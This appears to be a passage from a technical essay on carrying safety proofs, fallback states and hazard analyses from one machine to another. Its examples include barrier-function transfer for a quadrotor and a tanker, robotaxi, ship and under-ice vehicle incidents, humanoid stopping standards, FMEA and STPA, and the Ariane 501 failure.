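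where *α*<sub>*b*</sub> is the function in the model's barrier inequality. If the bounds in step 3 hold, *b*<sub>2</sub> then satisfies a barrier inequality of its own.

The condition involves only functions of a single number, so it gets no harder as the machine gets more complicated. Suppose *α*<sub>*b*</sub>(*s*) = *c*<sub>*b*</sub>*s*, *α*<sub>*V*</sub>(*s*) = *c*<sub>*V*</sub>*s* and *r*(*s*) = *c*<sub>*r*</sub>*s*, and write *λ* = *c*<sub>*b*</sub>/*c*<sub>*V*</sub>. If *λ* is not 1, the smallest margin that starts from a chosen value *η* at *s*<sub>0</sub> is

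*φ*(*s*) = *η*(*s*/*s*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*λ*</sup> + [*c*<sub>*r*</sub>/(*c*<sub>*V*</sub>(1 − *λ*))] (*s* − *s*<sup>*λ*</sup>*s*<sub>0</sub><sup>1−*λ*</sup>).

This is the version in Bousias and colleagues' appendix. The one in their main text lacks a factor of *s*<sup>*λ*</sup>. With a suitable *η* it reduces to a straight line,

*φ*(*s*) = *c*<sub>*r*</sub>*s*/(*c*<sub>*V*</sub> − *c*<sub>*b*</sub>),

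provided that *c*<sub>*V*</sub> is larger than *c*<sub>*b*</sub>. As an example, let *c*<sub>*b*</sub> = 1 and *c*<sub>*r*</sub> = 1.5, and take a state where the model's barrier stands at 5 and the mismatch *V* is 2:

| Decay rate *c*<sub>*V*</sub> | Margin *φ*(2) | Transferred barrier *b*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 6 | −1 (outside the safe set) |
| 1 or less | No valid margin | Undefined |

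The last row holds for curved margins as well as straight ones, because the condition would force *φ* below zero for small mismatches. If the margin exceeds *b*<sub>1</sub> at every state, the safe set is empty, so the mathematics still holds but certifies no state as safe.

The need for fast decay comes from this way of building the barrier. De Sa and Ames (2026), in *Lifting Safety Through Reduced-Order Model Architectures*, study a machine under a fixed controller and a closed, bounded safe set for its model. They prove that the set extends to a safe set for the full machine exactly when the machine's motion settles onto it, at any speed. Their theorem shows that the larger set exists but gives no formula for it.

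To enforce *b*<sub>2</sub>, Bousias and colleagues solve

minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>nom</sub>‖² subject to *A*(*x*<sub>2</sub>)*u* ≥ *c*(*x*<sub>2</sub>), with *u* within the actuator limits,

where *u*<sub>nom</sub> is the input the ordinary controller proposes. *A* describes how the input changes *b*<sub>2</sub>, and *c* collects everything else, including the allowance for mismatch.

### The quadrotor demonstration

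Bousias and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated quadrotor flying among fixed spherical obstacles. The abstract model was a point that can accelerate in any direction, whereas the full quadrotor can push only along its own vertical axis, so it has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. A planner found a collision-free path, but the smoothed trajectory computed from it cut through some obstacles. With the filter on, the quadrotor left that trajectory near the obstacles and otherwise stayed close to it. Its distance from the nearest obstacle remained positive throughout. They report a single flight, without a success rate over repeated trials.

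The margin *φ* is always zero in this example, so the flight does not test it, although they regard the flight as evidence that it works. The best-matching model state is the quadrotor's own position and velocity, so *V* = 0 and *φ*(0) = 0. The extra clearance in their plots must come from the obstacle radii, which they had enlarged beforehand. Testing the margin would require a real mismatch between the model and the machine. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes such a test for a related method, in which the links of a simulated humanoid were 20% heavier than its controller assumed.

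### Some input or every input?

By definition, a barrier function guarantees only that at least one input satisfies the inequality. In the proof of step 3, however, Bousias and colleagues state that the model's inequality holds for every input, and then apply it to whichever input the interface produces. Their main theorem therefore concludes that *b*<sub>2</sub> satisfies its inequality whatever the machine does. Taken literally, this would mean that a driver could accelerate towards a wall and stay safe, so the filter would be unnecessary.

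The proof requires only that, at each state in the new safe set, the machine has at least one available input whose translation satisfies the model's inequality. The quadrotor does not always have one. Suppose it is flying level at 2 m/s towards the centre of a 1-metre sphere, 5 m away at the same height. With both gains in the demonstration's barrier set to 1, *b*<sub>2</sub> is 4, so the state counts as safe. The inequality then requires *b*<sub>2</sub> to fall no faster than 4 per second, but it is falling at 12 per second. The point model could correct this by braking at 0.8 m/s². The quadrotor's thrust is vertical and has no effect on the inequality, and its torques affect it only once the quadrotor has tilted, so the quadratic program has no solution at that moment.

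The quadrotor can still stay safe, since it is 4 m from the surface and can tilt quickly, but the proof no longer covers it. The result guarantees that the quadrotor stays in the safe set only while the program keeps finding solutions and those solutions vary smoothly enough. Cohen and colleagues avoid this gap by fixing one controller for the model and requiring the inequality to hold only for the input that controller produces.

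Sometimes the shape of the safe set rules out the transfer. De Sa and Ames consider a satellite that has the same kind of thrust as the quadrotor and must stay in the shell between two spheres. Any smooth velocity field that points into the shell along both surfaces must be zero somewhere inside, for much the same reason that the hair on a ball cannot be combed flat everywhere. Near that point, the satellite would need thrust in directions it must first turn to reach, and they prove that no continuous controller can make it track the field. They had to replace the shell with a ring inside it. They write that a simplified model and its safety specification "cannot be designed in isolation".

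### When the actuators saturate

The two cars compared earlier, which brake at 7 and 3.5 m/s², also show how actuator limits can make a transfer fail. The stronger car's barrier is *h* = *d* − *v*²/14. At 100 km/h it reaches zero 55 m from the wall, where the stronger car can still just stop. In the weaker car at that point, *h* still falls at almost 14 m/s under full braking, so no input satisfies the inequality, and the car hits the wall at about 71 km/h even if it brakes fully. If the two cars' positions and speeds match exactly, *V* is zero, so a better choice of *φ* would not help.

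Molnar and Ames address this problem with a backup set, a small region where a backup controller can certainly keep the machine. The safe set consists of all states from which the backup controller would reach that region within a fixed time without violating the constraint. Under ideal tracking, the filter always has a solution because the backup controller's input is a valid choice. They simulated a four-legged robot that had to keep walking at 0.1 to 0.2 m/s and steer around an obstacle. Its backup manoeuvre, computed over the next 4 seconds, was to turn away as fast as possible and leave at full speed.

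Once the filter had to allow for lasting tracking errors, it could no longer be proved that a solution always exists, so the filter was allowed to break the constraint at a heavy penalty. The backup manoeuvre also has to suit the machine. A loaded tanker, for example, could hardly turn away from an obstacle in 4 seconds.

### A tanker with a car's barrier

The steam tanker from the previous section needs about 4,650 m to stop from 15 knots (7.7 m/s). Its abstract model could be a point that can brake at least as hard as a car, with the barrier *b*<sub>1</sub> = *d* − *v*²/14. At 15 knots this barrier is positive at any distance above 4.3 m.

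The interface in Bousias and colleagues' method translates the machine's inputs into the model's, so *V* measures how well the model can copy the machine. The point model can copy a slow tanker perfectly, so the mismatch is zero and the method's assumptions hold. The transferred barrier then classifies the tanker as safe when it is 5 m from a quay and moving at 15 knots. Bousias and colleagues do not discuss such a case, but it follows from their definitions. As in the quadrotor example, the transfer fails because the tanker has no input that matches the braking the barrier relies on.

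With Girard and Pappas's interface, which runs from model to machine, *V* measures how well the tanker can follow the point. This is what matters for safety, but no simulation function exists here. Suppose the two are moving together with *V* at zero when the point brakes like a car and stops within 4.3 m. *V* may not increase, so it would have to stay at zero and the tanker would have to stop in the same place, but the tanker continues for more than 4.6 km.

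Cohen and colleagues' definition is looser and allows a lasting error, but for the tanker the margin would have to cover those 4.6 km, which would leave no safe state in any harbour. An engineer could instead limit the point's braking to about 0.0064 m/s², so that it too needs 4,650 m to stop. A simulation function might then exist, but the car's barrier would no longer be valid for the model. The engineer would have to derive a new barrier from the tanker's dynamics, which is the work the transfer was meant to save. In the terms used earlier for strengths of transfer, the formula for *b*<sub>2</sub> carries over, but nearly all its contents have to be replaced.

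Simplified models can still work well for ships that move slowly enough. Meyer, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous and discrete abstractions for planning, applied to ship docking*, used equations for a 1:30 scale supply vessel in a 10 by 6.5 m harbour. Their simplified model has no mass, so its velocity can change instantly, but it moves forward at no more than 0.18 m/s. They calculated that a low-level controller would keep the vessel within about 0.43 m of the model despite small currents and wind forces.

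The planner then treats every pier as 0.43 m larger on each side and keeps the same distance from the harbour's edge. Two passages 3.5 m wide shrink to about 2.6 m, and any passage narrower than 0.86 m would have closed. The result also depends on thrusters that can push the vessel forwards and sideways and rotate it, all with unlimited force. A car-like model would suit this vessel badly because a car cannot slide sideways into a berth.

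### Smaller steps

A safety proof is easier to transfer when the robot stays the same. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* covers one robot on different maps. Its barrier depends on the obstacle's coordinates relative to the robot. If those coordinates determine their own rate of change to within a known error bound, a barrier condition checked once holds for every obstacle on every map. A robot with different dynamics would have different rates of change, so the check would have to be repeated.

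Other researchers keep a barrier designed for a nominal model and use data to learn how the real machine differs from it. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) reports that this worked for a simulated two-legged walker after changes to the mass and inertia of its links. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) cites work by Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani, who transfer safety controllers by learning an inverse dynamics model, which computes the input needed for a given motion. Bousias and colleagues suggest also learning the simulation function and the interface, since both are hard to derive by hand for complex machines.

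A learned simulation function *V* would need checking before it could support a proof, because an error in *V* makes the margin wrong. Even a correct *V* covers only the dynamics in the equations, so the proof does not cover a rudder that jams during a turn unless somebody has modelled that failure.

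## What is the safe fallback for a machine that cannot simply stop?

A machine's specification has to name a stable state for the machine to reach when it cannot continue its task safely, for example because a rudder jams or a battery fails. Road engineers call this state the minimal risk condition, a term from SAE's vocabulary for driving automation. The 2018 edition defined it only as a condition that reduces the risk of a crash, while the 2021 edition defines it as a "stable, stopped condition". Stopping suits a car, because a parked car needs no power, sensors or software to stay where it is.

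The emergency stop on a factory machine ultimately cuts power to the motors, on the assumption that a machine without power is harmless. That assumption is false for an aircraft in flight or a robot in mid-stride, and it holds only temporarily for a ship near rocks.

A definition that covers all these machines has to drop the word "stopped" and keep two requirements. For every fault the specification covers:

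1. From every permitted state, the faulty machine can reach a fallback state without passing through the failure set.
2. Once there, it stays safe without help until somebody can recover it.

Both requirements apply to the machine in its condition after the fault. Molnar and Ames's backup set has a similar structure, but they computed it for a robot in working order. A car that loses half its braking, for example, now brakes like the weaker of the two cars compared earlier, and a gap that was long enough before the fault may now be too short. The engineer therefore has to work out the permitted region using the weaker brakes.

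### Where a car stops

In June 2022, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in the middle of a San Francisco street and blocked it for a couple of hours, until employees moved them. That September, another robotaxi stopped on tram tracks and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, note that these vehicles were inside their operational design domain. Neither incident injured anyone directly, but a blocked road can keep people from leaving a dangerous area or reaching a hospital. Thieme and colleagues suggest that the robotaxis might have caused less disruption if they had driven to a parking space before stopping.

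Driving on is also risky, because the car needs its steering and perception for longer and has to interpret its situation correctly. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi, also in San Francisco, hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Investigators hired by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The better fallback therefore depends on what still works and what has just happened. A car that can no longer detect its surroundings should probably stop in its lane, but one that has lost only its map would usually be safer leaving a motorway lane where traffic is approaching from behind at 100 km/h.

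Some designs make a person the fallback. In the first recorded pedestrian death involving an automated vehicle, in 2018, the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash and did not slow down. The designers relied on the operator to take over, but Thieme and colleagues write that the operator was looking at a phone. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, and the braking figures used earlier give a stopping time of 3.3 seconds from that speed, so it could have stopped before the crash if someone had triggered the braking promptly.

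### Aircraft and ships

An aircraft's minimal risk condition is on the ground, so everything it needs to land has to keep working until it gets there. Garmin's Autoland, which the US regulator first approved in 2020 for a small single-engine aeroplane, takes over when the pilot can't fly. A passenger can activate it with a button, or it activates itself when it detects that the pilot is not responding. It chooses an airport by weighing distance, weather, fuel and runway length, announces its plan by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. Autoland covers the loss of the pilot, but it depends on the aircraft itself working properly.

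A drone that loses its radio link can usually still fly, and its operator programs a lost-link procedure in advance. In a common one, the drone waits for the link to return and, if it doesn't, climbs clear of obstacles, flies back to the launch point and lands. Air traffic controllers also need to know the procedure so they can keep other aircraft away from the drone. A small multirotor could instead land where it is, but landing on a busy road would repeat the robotaxis' mistake in a worse form.

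Some light aircraft carry a parachute for the whole airframe. It works without an engine, but it needs a few hundred feet of height to open, so it does not meet the first requirement just after take-off. An aircraft could not take off under a specification that lists the parachute as the only fallback.

A disabled ship can drift, anchor or hold its position. Drifting requires no equipment and may be safe for days in mid-ocean, but a ship drifting at one knot towards rocks five nautical miles away will reach them in five hours. Anchoring requires fairly shallow water, a seabed that holds the anchor and a ship that is moving slowly. In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost electrical power while leaving Baltimore. The pilot ordered an anchor dropped, but about four minutes after the first blackout the ship struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six road workers.

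Holding position keeps the ship off the rocks only while its thrusters, generators and position sensors work, so it meets the second requirement only if the ship has backups for them. IMO's guidelines on dynamic positioning, the automatic use of thrusters to hold a ship in place, grade vessels by the failures they can withstand. A class 2 vessel must keep its position after any single fault in an active component, such as a generator. A class 3 vessel must also do so after fire or flooding disables a whole compartment. IMO's code for autonomous ships leaves the fallback state to be defined for each ship, which is understandable given how much the options differ.

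### Surfacing under ice

An underwater vehicle in open water has perhaps the best fallback of all these machines, because it can float to the surface. Alden and Johnson explain in *Exploring Under The ice (& Keeping your AUV in one piece)* that builders can make the vehicle slightly buoyant and add a weight that it drops in an emergency. The ascent needs no propulsion, and the vehicle can transmit its position at the surface. It can also sink to the seabed if the water is shallower than the depth at which pressure would crush it, according to Griffiths and Trembanis in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*.

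On 16 February 2005 the British research vehicle Autosub2 became trapped under 250 m of ice, some 15 km inside the edge of the Fimbulisen, an Antarctic ice shelf. Ice shelves are the floating edges of continental ice sheets, and are typically about 180 m thick even at the seaward edge. According to the National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub*, a beacon gave the team the vehicle's exact position, but they had no way to reach it.

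*Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) attributes the loss to a technical failure that the board of inquiry could not identify without the vehicle. The board judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely. It put the chance that the original fault arose in manufacture or assembly at 52%, in maintenance at 25%, and in design at 14%. These figures are a group's agreed judgement, and Griffiths and Trembanis caution that reaching agreement this way can produce group-think.

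Fazackerley (2005), in *'The ice pack may shut the door in our face'*, had already reported that Autosub2 tried to float to the surface. The inquiry did not settle whether it did, but an abort would probably have made it try. The fault log of its successor, Autosub3, lists one abort as "to surface". If Autosub2 worked the same way, one of the two leading explanations is that its fallback operated as designed and pinned it against the ice.

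Autosub3's log shows how easily that could happen. In 2005 and 2006, onboard network failures led to aborts on three missions, and in one case later tests found bad crimp joints in the wiring. Before another mission, the crew found a distorted part that might have let the emergency weight fall out during the dive. In open water, scientists usually lose only some data to such faults, but an unnecessary ascent under an ice shelf can lead to the loss of the vehicle. One expert judged a software fault 700 times more likely to lead to loss under an ice shelf than in open water.

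Less is known about Ran, a seven-metre vehicle that disappeared in early 2024 on the last planned dive of an Antarctic expedition. The University of Gothenburg, which owned Ran, reports in *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* that it followed a programmed route without continuous contact and did not appear at the meeting point. Searchers used acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones but did not find it. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration says Ran is "very likely still deep under Dotson Ice Shelf" and dates the loss to the first weekend of February, although the university's later announcement gives January.

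Anna Wåhlin, who led the expedition, suspects that Ran got into trouble and that something then prevented it from getting out. Nobody has established whether an emergency procedure started, whether the vehicle lost power, or whether its navigation failed. Its replacement will have more robust decision support for emergencies and improved navigation, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*. These upgrades would make sense under several explanations of the loss, so they are weak evidence for any one of them.

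Engineers who send vehicles under ice choose fallback destinations other than the surface. The safest way out may be the route the vehicle came in by, even if it is longer, because that route is known to be passable. Alden and Johnson, engineers at the manufacturer ISE, also describe vehicles that can find their way home from 100 km away, or change their buoyancy, park against the underside of the ice and wait for a remotely operated vehicle to fetch them. Parking meets the second requirement only where a rescuer can reach the vehicle. Autosub2 was never recovered, although its location was known. Returning home requires propulsion and navigation, so it offers little protection against a loss of power, which the inquiry considered just as likely as an abort.

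### Robots that fall when the power goes

When a factory arm loses power, mechanical brakes normally lock its joints. Cutting power to a walking humanoid makes it fall, and Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. Prather and Keller's *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) puts the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg, and notes that such a machine could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath it.

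A rough model shows how quickly this happens. Treat the robot as a rigid pole with its mass concentrated at a height *h*, leaning at a small angle *θ*<sub>0</sub> when the motors stop. The angle then grows as

*θ*(*t*) = *θ*<sub>0</sub> cosh(*t*√(*g*/*h*)).

With *h* = 0.9 m, a lean of 1° grows to 30° in about 1.2 seconds. If the knees also give way, the robot hits the ground sooner. Its centre of mass drops by perhaps 0.75 m, which releases nearly 500 joules, about as much as a 10 kg weight falling 5 m.

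Machine-safety standards distinguish three kinds of stop. Category 0 removes power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power, and category 2 brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so the machine ends up without power. Category 1 gives a humanoid some time before the power is removed, but this helps only if the robot can reach a posture it can hold with its motors off.

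Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts how the company changed the way its humanoid Digit stops. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added an external safety controller, but this created a new hazard because the robot would fall if it lost communication with the controller. They later put a safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop, which heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes as keeping the actuators powered until the robot has stopped safely. The company still keeps its deployed robots behind barriers wherever their motion or stability could endanger employees. The industry as a whole was further behind. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) reports that Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told a 2025 trade show that humanoids lacked even the basic red stop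 button.

Agility's Pras Velagapudi told MIT Technology Review that a robot might have a set time to reach a safe state before it switches off, perhaps by dropping what it is carrying and going down on all fours. That would suit a warehouse, but it would be a poor fallback on a staircase or for the future humanoids that Prather and Keller imagine helping an elderly person out of bed. A robot with a faulty leg also could not do this.

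ISO, the international standards organisation, is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", including two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots. By the standard's definition, such a robot "could become unstable in the absence of power", so cutting the power in an emergency may not make it safe. According to ISO's proposal, the new standard is meant to fill a gap left by three others. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes these robots. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not address robots in industrial settings.

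The standard is a committee draft under review. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so publication would come around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards institute, opened a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a German and European standard. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, says the standard aims to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who chairs the working group, gave MIT Technology Review a similar description.

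The draft is therefore moving towards a goal-based rule, which states the result and lets the designer choose the means. This makes transfer between legged robots easier, since a four-legged robot can meet the goal by lying down and a two-legged one by kneeling. Each manufacturer then has to show that its own manoeuvre works. The draft does not extend the rule to road vehicles or to airborne, waterborne or underwater robots, all of which it excludes. It also excludes any robot used outside workplaces that are closed to the public or restrict public access.

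China may regulate humanoids more broadly. Its industry ministry is consulting until 9 December on plans for mandatory national standards, including mechanical and electrical safety standards (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). These are only proposals to write standards, so they do not yet specify what a humanoid should do when it has to stop.

### How long the fallback has to last

The machines differ most in how long they have to keep working after a fault. Suppose the equipment needed for the fallback fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, and the fallback takes *T* hours. The chance that the equipment fails before the machine gets there is

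1 − *e*<sup>−*λT*</sup> ≈ *λT*,

when *λT* is small. If the machine has *n* independent sets of equipment, each able to finish the job alone, the chance falls to about (*λT*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table assumes one failure per 10,000 hours and a target of at most one failed fallback per million faults. It counts only sets that still work after the first fault.

| Machine and fallback | Time needed | Failures per million with one set | Sets needed |
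|---|---|---|---|
| Car stopping in its lane from 100 km/h | 4.5 s | 0.13 | 1 |
| Car reaching the shoulder | 30 s (assumed) | 0.8 | 1 |
| Humanoid lowering itself to the floor | 5 s (assumed) | 0.14 | 1 |
| Underwater vehicle surfacing in open water | No propulsion needed | Depends on the weight release | 1 release |
| Underwater vehicle leaving an ice shelf, 15 km at 1.5 m/s (assumed speed) | 2.8 h | 280 | 2 |
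| Airliner diverting to an airport | 3 h (assumed) | 300 | 2 |
| Ship holding position until a tug arrives | 12 h (assumed) | 1,200 | 3 |

A car's specification might reasonably require one spare braking circuit. If the under-ice vehicle's specification likewise required one spare propulsion system, the chance of failure would be more than 2,000 times as high as the car's, because the spare has to run for hours.

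Another remedy is to make the existing equipment more reliable. A twin-engine airliner that loses an engine has only one left, so US rules require more reliable engines for longer diversions. The fleet may have at most 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for diversions of up to two hours, and at most 0.02 for up to three hours. At those limits, the remaining engine would fail in about 100 of every million two-hour diversions and 60 of every million three-hour diversions. Both rates are well above the table's target, but they apply only after a first shutdown, which is itself rare.

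Redundant monitors can do harm by triggering a fallback needlessly. Suppose each monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm during a dive. If either of two monitors can order an abort, the chance of a needless abort is about 2%. This is a nuisance in open water, but under ice it could mean losing the vehicle. Similarly, a humanoid robot that cuts its own power would fall. Requiring two of three monitors to agree reduces the chance of a needless abort to about 0.03%. But if each monitor also misses 1% of real faults, the three-monitor system misses 0.03% of them, compared with 0.01% when either of two monitors can order an abort.

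All these figures assume that failures are independent. If 5% of the failures in the under-ice vehicle disabled both sets at once, its fallback would fail about 14 times per million, compared with 0.08 if all failures were independent. Wiring is an obvious place for shared failures, since two batteries that feed the motor through one connector both become useless when that connector leaks. The Autosub2 inquiry singled out electrical connectors and harnesses for attention because the vehicle had so many connections and places where water could get in.

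## Which failures have to be identified afresh for each machine?

A fallback covers only the faults its designers thought of. Engineers look for those faults through hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system can cause harm. When a developer moves a specification to a new machine, how much of the old hazard list still applies depends partly on how the engineers compiled it.

### Starting from parts or from commands

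In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces each failure to its effect on the whole machine. In many versions, the analyst also scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first.

Suppose one row of the analysis is "steering actuator jams one degree off centre". A car on a motorway leaves its lane within about a second, while a loaded tanker drifts off course over several minutes. If both machines used the same make of actuator, an engineer could copy the description of the jam from one analysis to the other, but would have to work out the effect separately for each machine.

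FMEA tends to miss accidents in which nothing breaks. In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw. According to Thomas (2018), the software required 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear leg and a wheel speed of at least 72 knots before it enabled the braking systems. The aircraft touched down on one side first because of a crosswind, and its wheels slid over the water without spinning up. The software delayed the wheel brakes by 4 seconds and reverse thrust by 9. Two people died, although the software had worked as designed. Airbus later cut the threshold to 2 tons. The old threshold would also not have worked on a much smaller aircraft, since one weighing less than 12.6 tons could never put 6.3 tons on each leg.

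System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from commands instead. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the working instructions, and Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, summarises the four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure: which controller commands what, and what feedback it receives.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions.
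4. Work out the scenarios in which each unsafe action could occur.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) distinguishes four cases for the third step: a command is missing when safety requires it, is given when it is unsafe, comes too early or too late, or lasts for the wrong length of time. The cause identified in the fourth step is usually an error in the process model, the controller's internal record of what the machine and its surroundings are doing. In Warsaw, the process model recorded the aircraft as still in the air.

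The STPA method itself has moved between sectors fairly easily. It was already common in many industries but untried in the subsea industry when Kim and Lundteigen used it on subsea gas compression and well isolation in *Application of STPA to Subsea Systems* (2018).

### One command on three machines

The table applies the third step to the command "change course to avoid an obstacle". The entries are illustrative, and a real analysis would have many more.

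| Unsafe control action | Car | Cargo ship | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Drives under a high trailer | Runs down a small boat hidden in radar clutter | Hits a sloping ice face that reflects sonar away |
| Given when unsafe | Swerves into a cyclist | Turns into shallow water | Climbs into the ice above |
| Too early or too late | Turns when the tyres can no longer grip hard enough | Turns when the obstacle is closer than the ship's advance | Turns early and loses sight of the seabed it navigates by |
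| Stopped too soon or held too long | Straightens up and clips the obstacle with a rear wheel | Holds the rudder too long and swings past the new heading | Keeps circling until the battery is too low to get home |

The four row headings apply to every machine, but hardly any of the twelve entries could move to another column unchanged. The analyst turns each entry into a constraint, for example that the ship must begin its turn while the obstacle is still farther away than the ship's advance. For the tanker discussed earlier, the advance is 1,350 m, a figure that does not apply to a car.

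A few failures do carry over from one machine to another, usually because the two share a sensor or a blind spot. In *Experiences of main risks and mitigation in autonomous transport systems*, Johnsen, Hoem and colleagues (2019) studied 21 driverless carts that deliver food, medicine and laundry at a Norwegian hospital, moving at 2 km/h. The carts collided with forklifts because their lidar had a narrow vertical field of view and registered free space underneath. Johnsen and colleagues see a similarity to the fatal crash of a Tesla into a trailer crossing the road, so car developers could learn something from the carts' collisions.

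The remedy is harder to transfer. The hospital hung a black rubber skirt under the forklift, which was easy because it controlled the building and its traffic. Johnsen and colleagues suggest that a skirt might have made the trailer more visible too, but a carmaker cannot fit one to every trailer on the road.

### Water, air and ice

The fourth step of STPA turns up different causes for each machine, and many of them come from the medium around it.

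| Condition | Car | Aircraft | Ship | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No satellite positioning | Compares camera and lidar data with a map | Uses inertial navigation and radio beacons | Uses radar and landmarks near the coast | Normal whenever it is submerged |
| Acoustic link limits | Does not arise | Does not arise | Does not arise | Few data, with seconds of delay |
| Icing | Covered sensors, poor grip | Less lift, blocked air-speed probes | Frozen spray makes the ship top-heavy | Ice overhead blocks the way up |
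| Corrosion | Slow, found at inspections | Weakens the structure and speeds up cracking | Attacks the hull and seawater pipes | Attacks connectors and seals, which then leak |
| Flooding | Mostly on flooded roads | Rare | Loss of stability and buoyancy | Dead actuators and batteries, lost buoyancy |
| Sensor blinding | Low sun, spray, dirt | Cloud, for cameras | Waves and rain on radar | Silt for cameras, bubbles for sonar |

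A checklist with the single word "icing" would therefore cover four different problems. Losing satellite positioning is a fault for a car, but an underwater vehicle has to work without satellite positioning on every dive. Assuming its position error grows by 0.2% of the distance travelled, the vehicle will be 120 m off after 60 km under the ice, even if all its equipment is working. A humanoid working indoors also has to do without satellites, and one of its own arms may block its camera.

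Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 m/s, so an acoustic message to a vehicle 3 km away and the reply take 4 seconds in total. At 1.7 m/s, the vehicle moves almost 7 m in that time, so an operator could not steer it around something 5 m ahead, however good the link.

### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Nothing in its guidance hardware had failed. Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the report of the official inquiry, traces the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and motion. Its design, and especially its software, came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The failure unfolded as follows:

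1. Before launch, the unit aligns itself by working out which way is down and which way is north. On Ariane 4, this routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that a countdown halted in its last seconds could restart without a new alignment of 45 minutes or more. The feature had proved useful once, in 1989.
2. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and no use for the feature. The project kept it anyway, for commonality with Ariane 4.
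3. The routine converted a quantity related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The number did not fit, and the conversion produced an error.
4. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit had the same hardware and software, and had already shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier.
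5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces broke up the rocket.

The software relied on horizontal velocity staying low enough during those 40 seconds for the number to fit into 16 bits. This held for Ariane 4 because of its flight path, but not for Ariane 5. The developers had found seven variables at risk of this error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the processor's workload and partly because they thought the values were physically limited or had a large margin. If the variable grew in proportion to velocity, a fourfold margin on Ariane 4 would still have been too small for Ariane 5.

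Lions found no justification for the decision in the source code, and the large volume of documentation hid it from outside reviewers. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against that trajectory. A ground test with simulated accelerations would have exposed the error. The system-level simulations could also have exposed it, but they used a software stand-in for the unit.

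The shutdown rule was based on a second assumption, that an error means a random hardware fault and the backup is therefore healthy. Two identical programs given the same input fail together, so the earlier calculation for independent sets of equipment does not apply to them. An FMEA row with the entry "processor stops, backup takes over" would have looked reassuring. STPA directs more attention to flawed assumptions, but it would hardly have helped analysts who also lacked the new trajectory. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, accordingly treats the accident as a case study in system engineering.

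Lions recommended that engineers "identify all implicit assumptions made by the code" about the values it receives, and check them against the restrictions on the equipment's use. Anyone who reuses a component in a new machine needs a list of these assumptions at least as much as a record of the component's past failures. The code had not failed on Ariane 4 because that rocket's trajectory never brought the number near the limit.

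### Ship risk models without a crew

An inherited risk model can have similar gaps. Thieme, Utne and Haugen, in *Assessing Ship Risk Model Applicability to Marine Autonomous Surface Ships*, reviewed 64 collision and grounding models published since 2005. They worked out what an autonomous ship has to do safely without its usual crew and derived nine criteria for a suitable model.

| What the model should include | Models that fully meet the criterion |
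|---|---|
| Performance of software and control algorithms | 21 |
| Human-machine interfaces | 13 |
| Communication between ship and shore base | 6 |
| Communication between operators | 12 |
| Maintenance and reliability | 24 |
| Functional redundancy | 6 |
| Different operating modes and levels of autonomy | 14 |
| Communication with other vessels | 21 |
| Different crew levels | 10 |

Ten models met six or more of the criteria, but none was suitable for direct use on an autonomous ship. Counting 21 models as meeting the software criterion was generous, because they mostly included the failure of navigation aids and did not analyse the software in detail. Three of the ten best models covered crewless ships, but they were rather superficial because nobody had yet settled how such ships would be designed and operated.

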